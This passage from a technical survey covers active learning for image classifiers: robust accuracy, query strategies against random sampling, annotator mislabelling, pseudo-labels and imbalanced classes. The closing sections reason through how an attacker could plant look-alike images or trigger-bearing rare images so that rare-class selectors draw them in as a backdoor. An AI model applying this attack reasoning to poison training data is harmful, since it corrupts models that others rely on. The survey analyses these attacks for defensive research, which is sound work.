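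Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. In one test in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024), a network without adversarial training classified 6.7% of altered house numbers correctly under ten steps of PGD and none under AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger attacks. Robust accuracies in the rest of this section are for AutoAttack unless otherwise stated.

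### Why resistance takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require far more data than clean accuracy, even on a simple problem. In their problem, two classes have centres $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions, and each example is its class's centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, while $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

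At this noise level, a single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%, because the weak signals in the $d$ inputs add up. The classifier's weights $w$ are the average of the $n$ training examples, each multiplied by its label, $+1$ or $-1$.

An attacker can make the noise in those weights add up as well. The correct class starts with an average lead of about $d$ in the classifier's score. By moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the attacker reduces this lead by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If noise dominates the weights, the sum is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the classifier withstands the attack only if

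$$0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt n} < d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

When $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the required number of examples grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, the rate in the theorem. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32. In this model, robust learning on the larger photographs would take seven times as many examples at the same $\varepsilon$, while one example would still be enough for clean accuracy.

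No algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learner has an expected robust error close to one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. The bound assumes randomly drawn examples, so it leaves open whether choosing them would help.

Real images show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified nearly all the altered training images but only 47% of test images altered by PGD, compared with about 87% of clean test images. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew. A team that stops buying labels when clean accuracy stops rising may therefore stop too early.

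### Ten query strategies against random sampling

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, put adversarial training inside the active learning loop. The learner still scores and queries unaltered images, but it trains the model in each round on altered versions of the labelled ones. They compared 11 query strategies, including random sampling, on four image collections, and trained 15,105 models across six combinations of collection and network.

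With ordinary training, no strategy gave a robust accuracy above 0.20%. The table compares these results with those of adversarial training at the same label budgets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The "smallest perturbation" strategy queries the images whose predictions are easiest to change. Guo and colleagues designed the "entropy-matched" strategy after seeing the other results.

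| Training | Query strategy | MNIST, 5,000 labels | SVHN, 10,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 98.8 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 0.1 | 92.2 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial | Entropy | 98.5 / 51.9 | 71.0 / 21.6 | 71.7 / 32.0 |
| Adversarial | Core-set | 98.6 / 53.8 | 84.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 34.1 |
| Adversarial | Smallest perturbation | 98.4 / 52.5 | 81.8 / 23.2 | 81.1 / 36.9 |
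| Adversarial | Random | 98.3 / 63.9 | 81.3 / 28.2 | 75.3 / 37.4 |
| Adversarial | Entropy-matched | 98.6 / 67.7 | 81.4 / 29.8 | 75.0 / 38.7 |
| Adversarial | None (every image labelled) | 98.7 / 76.2 | 84.0 / 35.9 | 73.1 / 42.7 |

When the labeling budget ran out, all ten existing strategies had lower robust accuracy than random sampling in all six combinations, even the strategies that did well on clean images. On SVHN, core-set selection was 2.7 points ahead of random sampling on clean images but 4.5 points behind on altered ones.

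The difference is large when measured in labels. On MNIST, random sampling reached 54.1% robust accuracy with about 1,800 labels, and nine of the ten other strategies were still below that with 5,000. Random sampling also did better with 2,000 labels on Fashion-MNIST than any of the ten did with 6,000, and better with 4,000 on SVHN than any did with 10,000. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the other strategies later exceeded random sampling's early result.

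Adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data. With random queries, the drop was half a point on MNIST, six points on SVHN and 17 on CIFAR-10. Extra labels may not make up for this. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained normally on 200 labels had a clean accuracy of 74.2%, while one trained adversarially on all 60,000 had 72.6%.

The study lists a training perturbation of 0.3 for the colour photographs, almost ten times the 8/255 it uses in testing. This may be a misprint, but if it is not, the mismatch could affect the comparison. The significance tests also appear to treat successive rounds of the same run as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Random sampling nevertheless ranked consistently across networks and collections.

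### Matching the pool's mix of easy and hard images

Guo and colleagues suspected that the ten strategies chose unrepresentative images. To test this, they sorted images into 50 bins by entropy and measured how much the mix in each queried batch differed from the mix in the pool. On SVHN, strategies with a larger difference tended to produce less robust models. Across the ten strategies and random sampling, the correlation averaged −0.65 over the rounds and reached −0.84 in one round. With only 11 strategies in the comparison, random sampling alone could account for much of the correlation, because it has both the most representative batches and the highest robust accuracy.

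Uncertain images may be a poor choice here because adversarial training already pushes every example towards the boundary. If an image starts very close to the boundary, its altered version may cross even the best boundary available, and training on many such images could distort the model.

Their own strategy, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), keeps the mix of entropies in each batch the same as in the pool. In each round it

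1. computes the current model's entropy for every image in the pool,
2. sorts the images into 50 entropy bins, and
3. draws images at random from each bin, in proportion to the bin's size.

If $N_b$ of the pool's $N$ images are in bin $b$, a batch of $n$ queries takes about $nN_b/N$ images from that bin. This keeps the enrichment factor of every bin close to 1, so an attacker would gain little by planting images with high entropy.

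DRE beat random sampling by 1.1 to 3.8 points of robust accuracy in five of the six combinations and trailed it by 0.4 points in the sixth. A third of the way through the budget, DRE was slightly behind random sampling in two combinations.

Even these modest gains are larger than one would expect from how DRE works. Random sampling matches the pool on average, and DRE only removes the chance variation. In a batch of 200, a bin with 5% of the pool supplies ten images under DRE and ten, give or take three, under random sampling. These deviations largely cancel over many rounds, so it is unclear what would produce a gain of almost four points on MNIST.

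### Querying the images that are easiest to alter

The "smallest perturbation" strategy in the table comes from Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*. They wanted to query the images nearest to the decision boundary, but a deep network's boundary has no simple shape from which to compute a distance. An adversarial attack can estimate the distance by finding a small change $r$ that alters the prediction. The query score is the length of that change,

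$$\|r\|_2, \quad\text{where the model gives different predictions for } x \text{ and } x+r,$$

and the learner queries the images with the lowest scores.

They found $r$ with an attack called DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the same projection that the boundary attackers used to create their planted points, so those points would rank at the top here.

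The learner gets one label for each chosen image and adds both the original $x$ and the altered copy $x+r$ to the training set with that label. The change is small enough that the true class should stay the same, so the copy does not need to be labeled separately.

Ducoffe and Precioso report how many labels each strategy needed to come within half a point of the accuracy of a model trained on the full data set. On MNIST with a small network, their strategy needed 1,210 labels and core-set selection needed 1,810. On a collection of shoe and handbag pictures, however, theirs needed 1,070 and core-set selection needed 860. In a timing test with 800 candidates, their strategy chose ten queries in about two minutes, while core-set selection took 13 to 15 minutes.

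They expected the altered copies to make the network more robust, but measured only clean accuracy. The copies probably help little against a strong attack. The learner makes each copy once, against a model that the next round replaces, while PGD training makes new adversarial examples throughout training. DeepFool also stops as soon as the prediction changes, and Ye and colleagues argue that examples that barely cross the boundary can be too weak to prepare a model for AutoAttack.

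Guo and colleagues tested this strategy without the altered copies to compare all the strategies fairly, so their results concern only the choice of images. On CIFAR-10, that choice offered the best compromise in the table, with clean accuracy 5.8 points above random sampling and robust accuracy only half a point below. On MNIST, it lost 11 points of robust accuracy for almost no gain.

### Dishonest annotators and poisoned pools

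Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, also add altered copies under the same label, but choose queries by diversity. Their learner clusters the pool and, within each cluster, queries the images farthest from anything already labelled. After retraining, it tests the new model on a small labelled set hidden from the attacker.

If accuracy on the secret set falls by more than a threshold, three other annotators relabel the latest batch. The learner discards any image on which the three disagree. If they agree with one another but not with the original annotator, the learner lowers its trust in that annotator.

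Lin and colleagues chose three annotators so that at least one would almost certainly be right, but they keep an image only if all three agree. With the 5% rate of honest mistakes in their experiments, all three annotators give the correct label 86% of the time, so a check discards about one good image in seven. Each check also requires three more labels per image, which brings the total cost for that batch to four times the original.

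They tested the method on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. Without an attack, it reached 89% accuracy with an average of 572 labels, compared with 1,186 for random sampling. When one of 11 annotators labelled every airplane as a frog, the method still reached 89% with about 1,000 labels, while random sampling stayed near 50% even with all 3,000.

The drop in random sampling's accuracy to near 50% is hard to explain. If the 11 annotators had shared the work equally, only about 9% of the airplanes would have had the wrong label, which should not reduce a two-class model to guessing. If the dishonest annotator had labelled everything, every training image would have been labelled "frog", and accuracy should then be near 50%.

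The poisoning test used feature collisions aimed at individual test images. Lin and colleagues kept only the 67 planted images that had fooled the baseline model, which gives any other model an advantage. They report that both methods had similar overall accuracy under this attack and that theirs needed half the labels. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged even when it succeeds, so this result does not show that the defence worked.

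Their experiments do not include an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could place images far from all the labelled ones, which this query strategy selects first. A poisoned image with a correct label would pass the relabelling, and an attack on a single target would not trigger the accuracy check in the first place. A dishonest annotator could also mislabel a few images per round, and the check could miss the slow decline because it compares each model only with the previous one. The study does not measure accuracy on adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether the altered copies protected the model at test time.

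### Letting a model label the rest of the pool

Newer robust training methods need fewer labels, mainly because they also use unlabelled images. A model trained on a few labels predicts classes for the remaining images, and adversarial training then uses these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were real labels.

Ye and colleagues did this with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, or 8% of the training images. They first trained a "teacher" model with FixMatch, a standard method for learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled images. The teacher had 95.1% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy at all. They then trained a second model adversarially on the whole collection, using the teacher's pseudo-labels. For each image $x$ they took the PGD version $x_{\text{pgd}}$ and moved part of the way towards it:

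$$x' = \alpha\,x_{\text{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\,x.$$

A binary search finds the largest $\alpha$ for which the wrong class leads the right one by no more than a set margin. Images near the boundary therefore get weaker changes than images far from it. The loss also includes the full PGD version of each image, which helps the model resist stronger attacks.

The best version reached 84.6% clean and 52.0% robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training on all 50,000 labels reached 84.9% and 49.2% in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025). The networks and training details differ, but pseudo-labels appear to have replaced 46,000 real labels with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of this result comes from the pseudo-labels themselves, since an older method with the same teacher and the same 4,000 labels already reached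 50.7% robust accuracy.

Training with fewer labels depends on having an accurate teacher model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a teacher trained with 4,000 labels had 59.7% clean accuracy, and the models that learned from it reached only about 26% robust accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues studied which extra images are worth using. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added synthetic images with pseudo-labels. To find images near the boundary, they clustered the images by their features and picked those almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. The method reduces computing time but not the number of labels needed.

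| Synthetic images added | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 200,000, chosen at random | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
| 200,000, chosen by clustering | 57.2% | 15.3 hours |
| All 1,000,000 | 58.4% | 57.1 hours |

Here images near the boundary helped more than random ones, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. The difference may be that this model already had 50,000 labelled images to cover the ordinary cases. The selection also worked best when only 40% of the chosen images lay near the boundary, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that choosing only such images leads to overfitting. Boundary images may therefore be useful as a supplement to ordinary ones but harmful when they make up most of a small training set.

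Other recent work reduces labelling in narrower settings. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a model to a new kind of image using pseudo-labels and features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. It first accepts only pseudo-labels with at least 85% confidence, then lowers this threshold in each cycle. *SAGE* (2025) does use active learning to train the part of a network-intrusion detector that selects a defence for each input. It reports that labelling 1% of the attack data worked as well as labelling all of it, or better by up to 3.4 points.

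Neither Ye and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues used a query strategy to choose which images people label. A good strategy might improve the teacher, and so its pseudo-labels, without filling the robust model's training set with unusual images. However, pseudo-labelling assumes that the pool contains no planted images. A learner that trains on the whole pool trains on every planted image, while one that labels a random 10% of the pool takes in only about a tenth of them.

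## Image classification with very unequal classes

Most of the image collections so far had classes of similar size, but many real pools do not. Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *GALAXY*, give the example of an insurance company that wants to recognise kinds of roof damage when almost all of its photographs show undamaged roofs. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide in such cases. With 9,900 common images and 100 rare ones, a model that calls every image common is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class:

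$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correctly classified examples of class } k}{N_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $N_k$ is the size of class $k$. A model that never predicts the rare class scores 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether active learning helps when the classes in a pool are very unequal. Ertekin, Huang and colleagues argued in *Learning on the Border* (2007) that it does, because the classes are much more balanced near the decision boundary than in the whole pool. Zhang and colleagues found that on very skewed pools, uncertainty sampling queries mostly the common class. Both claims can be true, depending on where the model puts its boundary.

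### When the boundary is a good place to look

Suppose a model ranks the 10,000 images from most to least likely to be rare, with this invented but plausible result:

| Position in the ranking | Rare images | Common images | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 51–150 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| 151–350 | 12 | 188 | 6% |
| 351–1,350 | 6 | 994 | 0.6% |
| 1,351–10,000 | 2 | 8,648 | 0.02% |

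Suppose uncertainty sampling takes the 50 images on each side of the point where the model's probability crosses 0.5. If that point is at position 100, the 100 queries include 35 rare images, an enrichment factor of 35, and Ertekin and colleagues are right. If it is at position 250, the queries include about six. At position 850, the expected number is less than one, which is worse than random sampling.

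A misplaced threshold harms the learner only when the model calls too many images rare. If the model calls too few rare, the threshold moves to the top of the list, where most images are rare. Ertekin and colleagues describe this as the usual error of standard algorithms on skewed data. The opposite error may partly explain the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with a loss that gives each class equal total weight. If one labelled image in 100 is rare, it counts as much as the other 99 together, which probably pushes the threshold far into the common class. The 2007 support vector machine used no such weights.

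The two studies also differ in how skewed their data were. Ertekin and colleagues tested synthetic data with 2 to 32 common examples for each rare one, while the most skewed pools in the GALAXY study have about 99. According to *Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets* (Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot, 2022), a later chapter by Attenberg and Ertekin (2013) found that a high degree of imbalance biases the selection towards the common classes, and that examples close to the boundary can represent the rare class poorly.

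Mild imbalance can cause the same problem in neural networks. Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification*, cut half of the classes in CIFAR-10 to 30% of their size. Standard strategies chose images that reflected the pool's imbalance, and their selections became more skewed with each round. But Aggarwal and colleagues found that margin sampling balanced the labels on photographs of indoor scenes about as well as their own method did. The 2007 claim therefore holds in some cases, but a team cannot rely on it for a new pool.

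Ertekin and colleagues also proposed a shortcut that matters for rare classes. Their learner draws 59 random examples before each query and takes the one nearest to the boundary. With 95% probability, at least one of the 59 is among the nearest 5% of the whole pool, because

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4.$$

This was four to ten times faster than searching everything, with similar predictive performance. In the pool above, however, a random sample of 59 images contains no rare ones 55% of the time, so even a perfect model could pick a rare image in at most 45% of the early queries.

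### How GALAXY searches the ranking

GALAXY keeps the model's ranking and ignores its threshold. It looks for the places in the list where the labels change, as follows.

1. The learner trains a network on the labelled images. For each class $k$, it sorts the pool by the probability of class $k$ minus the highest probability of any class. This score is zero for every image the model assigns to class $k$, so the learner orders those images by the probability itself.
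2. In each list, it looks for two labelled images, one in class $k$ and one outside it, with as few images between them as possible. It takes the closest such pair from all the lists.
3. It queries the image halfway between the two. The answer gives it a closer pair, and it repeats the step until two neighbours in the list have different labels. Zhang and colleagues call this a cut.
4. When it has no pairs left to bisect, it queries images a little further out on both sides of the cuts it has found.
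5. After 100 labels, it retrains the network and sorts the pool again.

A perfect ranking might put all the rare images in positions 1 to 100 while the model's threshold is at position 850. With 100 queries per round, uncertainty sampling would query positions 801 to 900 and get only common images. If GALAXY already has a rare label at position 40 and a common one at position 1,000, it queries positions 520, 280, 160, 100, 130, 115, 107, 103 and 101, and finds the cut between 100 and 101. These nine queries find one rare image. GALAXY divides the other 91 queries between the two sides of the cut, so it finds about 46 rare images in the round.

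Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes, on the assumption that the ranking separates them perfectly. If the first $z$ bisections all land on common images and $n'$ images then remain to be searched, the expected number of rare queries divided by the expected number of common ones is at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\log_2 n'}{z+\tfrac12\log_2 n'}.$$

With $z=6$ and $n'=16$, this gives at least one rare query for every four common ones, from a part of the list where common images outnumber rare ones by about 64 to one. The proof assumes that the cut is equally likely to fall at any possible position among the remaining images. Zhang and colleagues also prove that uncertainty sampling can find no rare images in the worst case over possible positions of the best threshold. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

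GALAXY needs at least one labelled image of the rare class before it can start bisecting. In the example, a random starting set of 100 images would contain no rare-class images about 37% of the time, and finding the first one is a problem of searching for very rare examples. GALAXY also needs the label for each query before it can choose the next, so a team cannot divide a batch among several annotators.

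### How wrong labels multiply in a skewed pool

Label noise damages a rare class much more than the overall error rate suggests. If annotators mislabelled 10% of the images in each class of the example, they would label 990 common images and only 90 rare images as rare. About 92% of the "rare" labels would then be wrong, compared with 10% if the two classes were the same size.

A team could ask a second annotator to check every image labeled rare and keep only the labels on which both agree. In 1,000 randomly chosen images, the first annotator would label about 108 as rare, 99 of them wrongly. After the second annotator labeled those 108 images, about 18 rare labels would remain, and ten of them would still be wrong, even if the two annotators made their mistakes independently.

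The same check is far more useful with balanced querying. If 46 of 100 queried images truly belong to the rare class, about 47 get the rare label and only five of those labels are wrong. Confirming the 47 takes 47% more labels and leaves an error rate of about 1.4%. A query strategy that finds the rare class therefore also helps protect it from label noise, as long as the strategy can still find that class despite the wrong labels.

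Bisection works poorly when labels can be wrong. If each label had a 10% chance of being wrong, all nine answers in the GALAXY example would be correct only 39% of the time. Suppose the annotator wrongly marks position 520 as rare. GALAXY then finds a false cut next to it. It can still find the true cut after it queries a neighbour of 520 and gets a common label. But it then keeps dividing its queries between the two cuts, even though all the images around the false one are common.

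Nuggehalli and colleagues prove that if each label is wrong with probability $\eta$ and GALAXY makes $b$ queries in a round, it finds at least one extra cut with probability at least $1-(1-\eta)^{b/2}$, which is close to 1 when batches are large. For 100 queries and 10% noise, the bound is 99.5%. Even without noise, an imperfect ranking contains many cuts. A single labelled rare image far down the list, among thousands of common ones, can lead GALAXY to query its neighbours.

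### One noisy threshold for each class

Nuggehalli and colleagues designed DIRECT to look for a single best threshold in each list. It is the position $j$ with the fewest errors, if the learner called everything above it rare and everything below it common:

$$E(j) = (\text{common images above } j) + (\text{rare images below } j).$$

In the ranking with five bands, a threshold at position 50 gives $5+55=60$ errors, one at position 150 gives $70+20=90$, and one at position 350 gives $258+8=266$. The best threshold is near position 50, where rare images stop outnumbering common ones, so the images around it are fairly balanced. About 62 of the 100 images nearest to position 50 would be rare, wherever the model's own threshold lies.

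The learner can't compute $E(j)$ for the whole pool because it doesn't have the labels. It has to estimate the best position from a few labels that may be wrong, which is the noisy threshold problem from the theory section. DIRECT uses half of each round's budget for this estimate and divides that half equally among the classes.

1. For each class, the learner starts with the shortest interval in the list outside which every known label agrees with the ranking.
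2. It draws a small group of images at random from the interval and gets all their labels at once.
3. For every possible threshold, it counts the errors among the labelled images.
4. It keeps a shorter interval, chosen so that the thresholds at both ends have as few errors as possible, and returns to step 2 until the share for this class runs out.
5. After doing this for all classes, it spends the other half of the budget on the images closest to the estimated thresholds.

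With two classes and 100 labels per round, each class gets 25 labels for the search. If the learner requests them in groups of five, it can shrink the interval in five steps. An interval of 1,000 images shrinks by a factor of about four at each step, to 250, 63, 16, 4 and finally 1.

A wrong label changes each error count by at most one, so it seldom decides the outcome alone, though it can in a bisection. A wrong label far down the list mainly widens the starting interval. The groups also allow parallel work, because five annotators can label a group of five at the same time.

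DIRECT is less cautious than the algorithm of Balcan and colleagues, which discards a threshold only on strong evidence. DIRECT shrinks the interval on a fixed schedule so that the search ends when the labeling budget runs out, and it could drop the best threshold if the labels in a group happened to be unrepresentative. This risk should grow with the number of classes. With ten classes, a round of 100 labels leaves only five per class for the search, so DIRECT has to shrink the whole interval in one step. Nuggehalli and colleagues rely on earlier theory for DIRECT's guarantees.

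### Pools and label savings

Both teams made skewed pools from standard collections by merging most of the classes into one large "other" class. Nuggehalli and colleagues also used collections with naturally unequal classes. The table lists the main pools and their imbalance ratios.

| Pool | Classes | Imbalance ratio | GALAXY study | DIRECT study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, merged | 2 or 3 | 0.11–0.13 | Yes | Yes |
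| CIFAR-100, merged | 2, 3 or 10 | 0.010–0.011 | Yes | Yes |
| SVHN, merged | 2 or 3 | 0.07–0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 2 | 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 62 | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 14 | 0.00005 | No | Yes |

Only the CIFAR-100 pools in the GALAXY study are as skewed as the example with 9,900 and 100 images. In the others, the largest class is roughly 8 to 14 times the size of the smallest.

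Zhang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and collected up to 5,000 labels in batches of 100. On SVHN with two classes, GALAXY reached 92% balanced accuracy with 1,700 labels, 32% fewer than the 2,500 needed by the next best of eight other strategies. On CIFAR-100 with three classes, it reached 66% with 1,600 labels, 27% fewer than the 2,200 needed by the next best. Three of the other strategies, including BADGE, had only one run each because of the computation required.

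Zhang and colleagues computed balanced accuracy on the pool itself, including the images the learner had already labelled, which may favour strategies that find many rare images. If a learner has labelled half of the rare class and its network has memorised those labels, the network gets at least half of that class right even if it has learned nothing that generalises. This cannot explain all of GALAXY's lead, because two other strategies, SIMILAR and one that queries the images most likely to be rare, collected more rare images than GALAXY but had lower balanced accuracy. They selected images the model already classified with high confidence, which apparently improved it less.

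Similarly, DIRECT (2025) collected slightly fewer rare images than GALAXY but usually reached higher balanced accuracy. Among the pools without label noise, GALAXY stayed slightly ahead only on CIFAR-100 with two classes. On SVHN, DIRECT needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling. Requesting labels in groups of five made very little difference to its accuracy.

When Nuggehalli and colleagues gave 20% of the images in that pool a wrong label, the order reversed. The existing strategies did worse than random sampling, while DIRECT saved more than 60% of the labels that random sampling needed. In the abstract, they claim a saving of over 60% compared with the best earlier methods. This experiment is the clearest support for that figure, so a team with reliable annotators should expect a smaller saving. DIRECT also did best in the other noise experiments, where 10% or 15% of the labels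 were wrong.

Although pseudo-labels helped robust training, Nuggehalli and colleagues found that FlexMatch, a method that uses them, performed poorly with a large pretrained network when the pool had both unequal classes and wrong labels. They went back to ordinary training for those tests.

The iWildCam results need some caution. The pool has about 130,000 images, so an imbalance ratio of 0.00005 means that the smallest class has at most five images. That class makes up one fourteenth of the balanced accuracy, so a single image in it can move the score by 1.4 percentage points or more.

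### Putting class balance into the selection rule

GALAXY and DIRECT balance the classes indirectly, by searching for a good place in the ranking. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues put the balance into the selection objective. Their learner chooses the batch $S$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i\in S} H(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{c}\Big|\,\omega_c-\sum_{i\in S}p_{ic}\Big|,$$

where $H(x_i)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for image $i$, $p_{ic}$ is the probability it gives to class $c$, and $\omega_c$ is the number of images that class $c$ still lacks. With ten classes, 1,000 labels so far and a batch of 500, each class should have 150 labels after the round. If a class has 40, its $\omega_c$ is 110, and the learner tries to pick images whose probabilities for that class add up to 110. A larger $\lambda$ makes the batch more balanced and less uncertain.

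They tested this by keeping all, 30% or 10% of the images in half the classes. The table gives the average accuracy gain over plain entropy sampling across four rounds, in percentage points.

| Share kept in half of the classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| 30% | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 100% (balanced pool) | −0.1 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the gain was as large on the balanced pool as on the most skewed one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting a bias in entropy sampling, which chooses some classes more often than others even when all are equally common.

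All these experiments started with a balanced labelled set containing 10% of the original images. A team facing a rare class would not have such a set. The method depends on it because the probabilities $p_{ic}$ are useful only if the model can already recognise the rare class.

Aggarwal and colleagues use a simpler rule. After each round, the learner counts the labels in every class and treats classes below the average as minority classes. It then fills each minority class's shortfall with images that the model predicts belong to that class. If there are too many candidates, the learner chooses among them by certainty, uncertainty or diversity, and if there are too few, it fills the rest of the batch by random or margin sampling.

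This rule is meant to help whether or not the prediction is right. If it is right, the rare class gains an example. If it is wrong, Aggarwal and colleagues expect the image to be especially informative, because it lies near the rare class and helps the model learn where that class ends.

They tested the rule on skewed versions of three image collections: CIFAR-100, a set of food photographs and a set of indoor scenes, with 8,000 labels in 16 rounds. The version that chose diverse candidates did best overall, with consistent gains on CIFAR-100 and the food photographs and mixed results on indoor scenes after about 3,000 labels. The version that chose the most certain candidates balanced the labels well at first, but on two of the three collections it ended with the least balanced labels of the three versions, probably because it had learned too narrow a picture of each rare class to find the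 remaining examples.

### Letting the labels choose the strategy

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, avoid choosing one rule in advance. Their method, TAILOR, has a list of candidate strategies, from tens to hundreds of them, and learns which ones bring in labels from under-represented classes. Each label of class $c$ earns the strategy that found it a reward of

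$$\frac{1}{K\,\max(1,\,n_c)},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of labels the class had before the round. With 95 common and five rare labels, a new rare label earns 19 times as much as a common one.

TAILOR treats the choice of strategy as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines. For each strategy, it keeps a probability distribution over the mix of classes that the strategy tends to find. Before every query, it draws a mix from each distribution and picks the strategy whose mix would give the highest reward. Strategies with little evidence have wide distributions, so they still get tried. After each round, TAILOR multiplies the weight of older evidence by 0.9, because a strategy that found many rare images early may run out of them.

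TAILOR was about as accurate as the best candidate strategy, or better, on nine of ten datasets. On one of these, a set of celebrity portraits called CelebA, it clearly beat every candidate by combining several of them. On the tenth, Caltech256, least-confidence sampling was more accurate, even though TAILOR collected more balanced labels. TAILOR's main benefit is that a team doesn't have to know the best strategy beforehand.

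In *Learning Objective-Specific Active Learning Strategies with Attentive Neural Processes* (2023), Bakker, van Hoof and Welling tested a range of strategies, including the one by Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues, on four datasets in which they had cut half of the classes to a tenth of their size. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy beat random sampling but the average strategy did not, with or without the cut. No strategy was consistently best across the datasets, and they concluded that the strategies generally did worse on the skewed pools. They did not test GALAXY, DIRECT or TAILOR.

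### The price on balanced pools

A team may not know how skewed its pool is, so it matters how much these methods hurt performance when the classes are equal in size. The best evidence is for the balance term of Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues. On a balanced pool, adding it to entropy sampling lowered performance by at most 0.15 percentage points in any round, and on CIFAR-100 it raised performance by up to two points.

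Zhang and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that most strategies, including their own GALAXY, perform about equally well on balanced pools. The DIRECT study has no results for balanced pools. DIRECT uses half of its labeling budget to find thresholds, but those labels also go into the training set. The loss is therefore the difference in value between an image drawn from the search interval and one chosen for its uncertainty, which is probably small with two classes.

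Aggarwal and colleagues did not test a balanced pool either, but the outcome is fairly predictable from their rule. Suppose a learner has 1,000 random labels from ten equal classes. By chance, the smaller classes would be about 38 labels short of an equal share in total, so in a batch of 500 the rule would choose about 38 images and leave the other 462 or so to the fallback. Random sampling gave slightly better overall results as the fallback in the skewed tests, but here it would lose nearly all the advantage of active learning. Margin sampling would be the safer fallback if the pool might be balanced.

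Zhang, Shao and colleagues left balanced pools to future work. Their closest case is ImageNet, where the smallest class is 56% of the size of the largest. TAILOR matched the best candidate strategy there in a single run. With equal classes, most strategies would receive similar rewards, so TAILOR would choose among them almost at random. How far it fell short of the best strategy would then depend on how many candidates were weak.

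### Planted images that resemble the rare class

An attacker who knows that a learner selects for a rare class can supply examples that appear to belong to that class. None of the experiments on GALAXY, DIRECT, TAILOR, the balance term or the minority rule included an attacker, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

The simplest attack would add common images that the model mistakes for rare ones, which would waste labels. Suppose an attacker adds 300 of these to the pool of 10,000, and the model ranks them together with the 100 rare images at the top. About three quarters of the images that Aggarwal and colleagues' rule selects for the rare class would then be planted. DIRECT would do no better, because rare images would no longer outnumber common ones anywhere near the top. The best threshold would move to the start of the list, and the learner would query the images there.

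Labeling the planted images correctly would not stop either the minority rule or the balance term from favoring similar images in the next round. Each planted image turns out to belong to a common class, so the rare class is as short of labels as before. TAILOR should respond better, since a strategy that keeps returning common images loses its reward.

Aggarwal and colleagues' argument about informative mistakes suggests that the model would learn to tell the planted images from real rare ones, which would weaken the attack. An attacker could prevent this with feature collisions if the learner uses a frozen network. On two of the three collections, Aggarwal and colleagues found that a frozen network with a simple classifier was more accurate than a fine-tuned one throughout their experiments, but using it would also leave them open to this attack.

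A backdoor is a greater danger, because the planted images do belong to the rare class. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on 50 genuine rare images and adds them to the pool. A random sample of 1,000 would include about five of them. A learner that is good at finding the rare class would query most of them, so the attacker would not need to search for uncertain variants, which Zhi and colleagues' attack required. If the learner queried all 150 rare images, a third of them would carry the trigger. With a loss that gives both classes equal weight, those 50 images would make up a sixth of the training weight, although they are 5% of the labels.

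The attacker would first have to look through about 5,000 images from the same source to find 50 from a class that makes up 1% of them. TAILOR could make the attack more damaging, because it gives a high reward to whichever strategy found each planted image.

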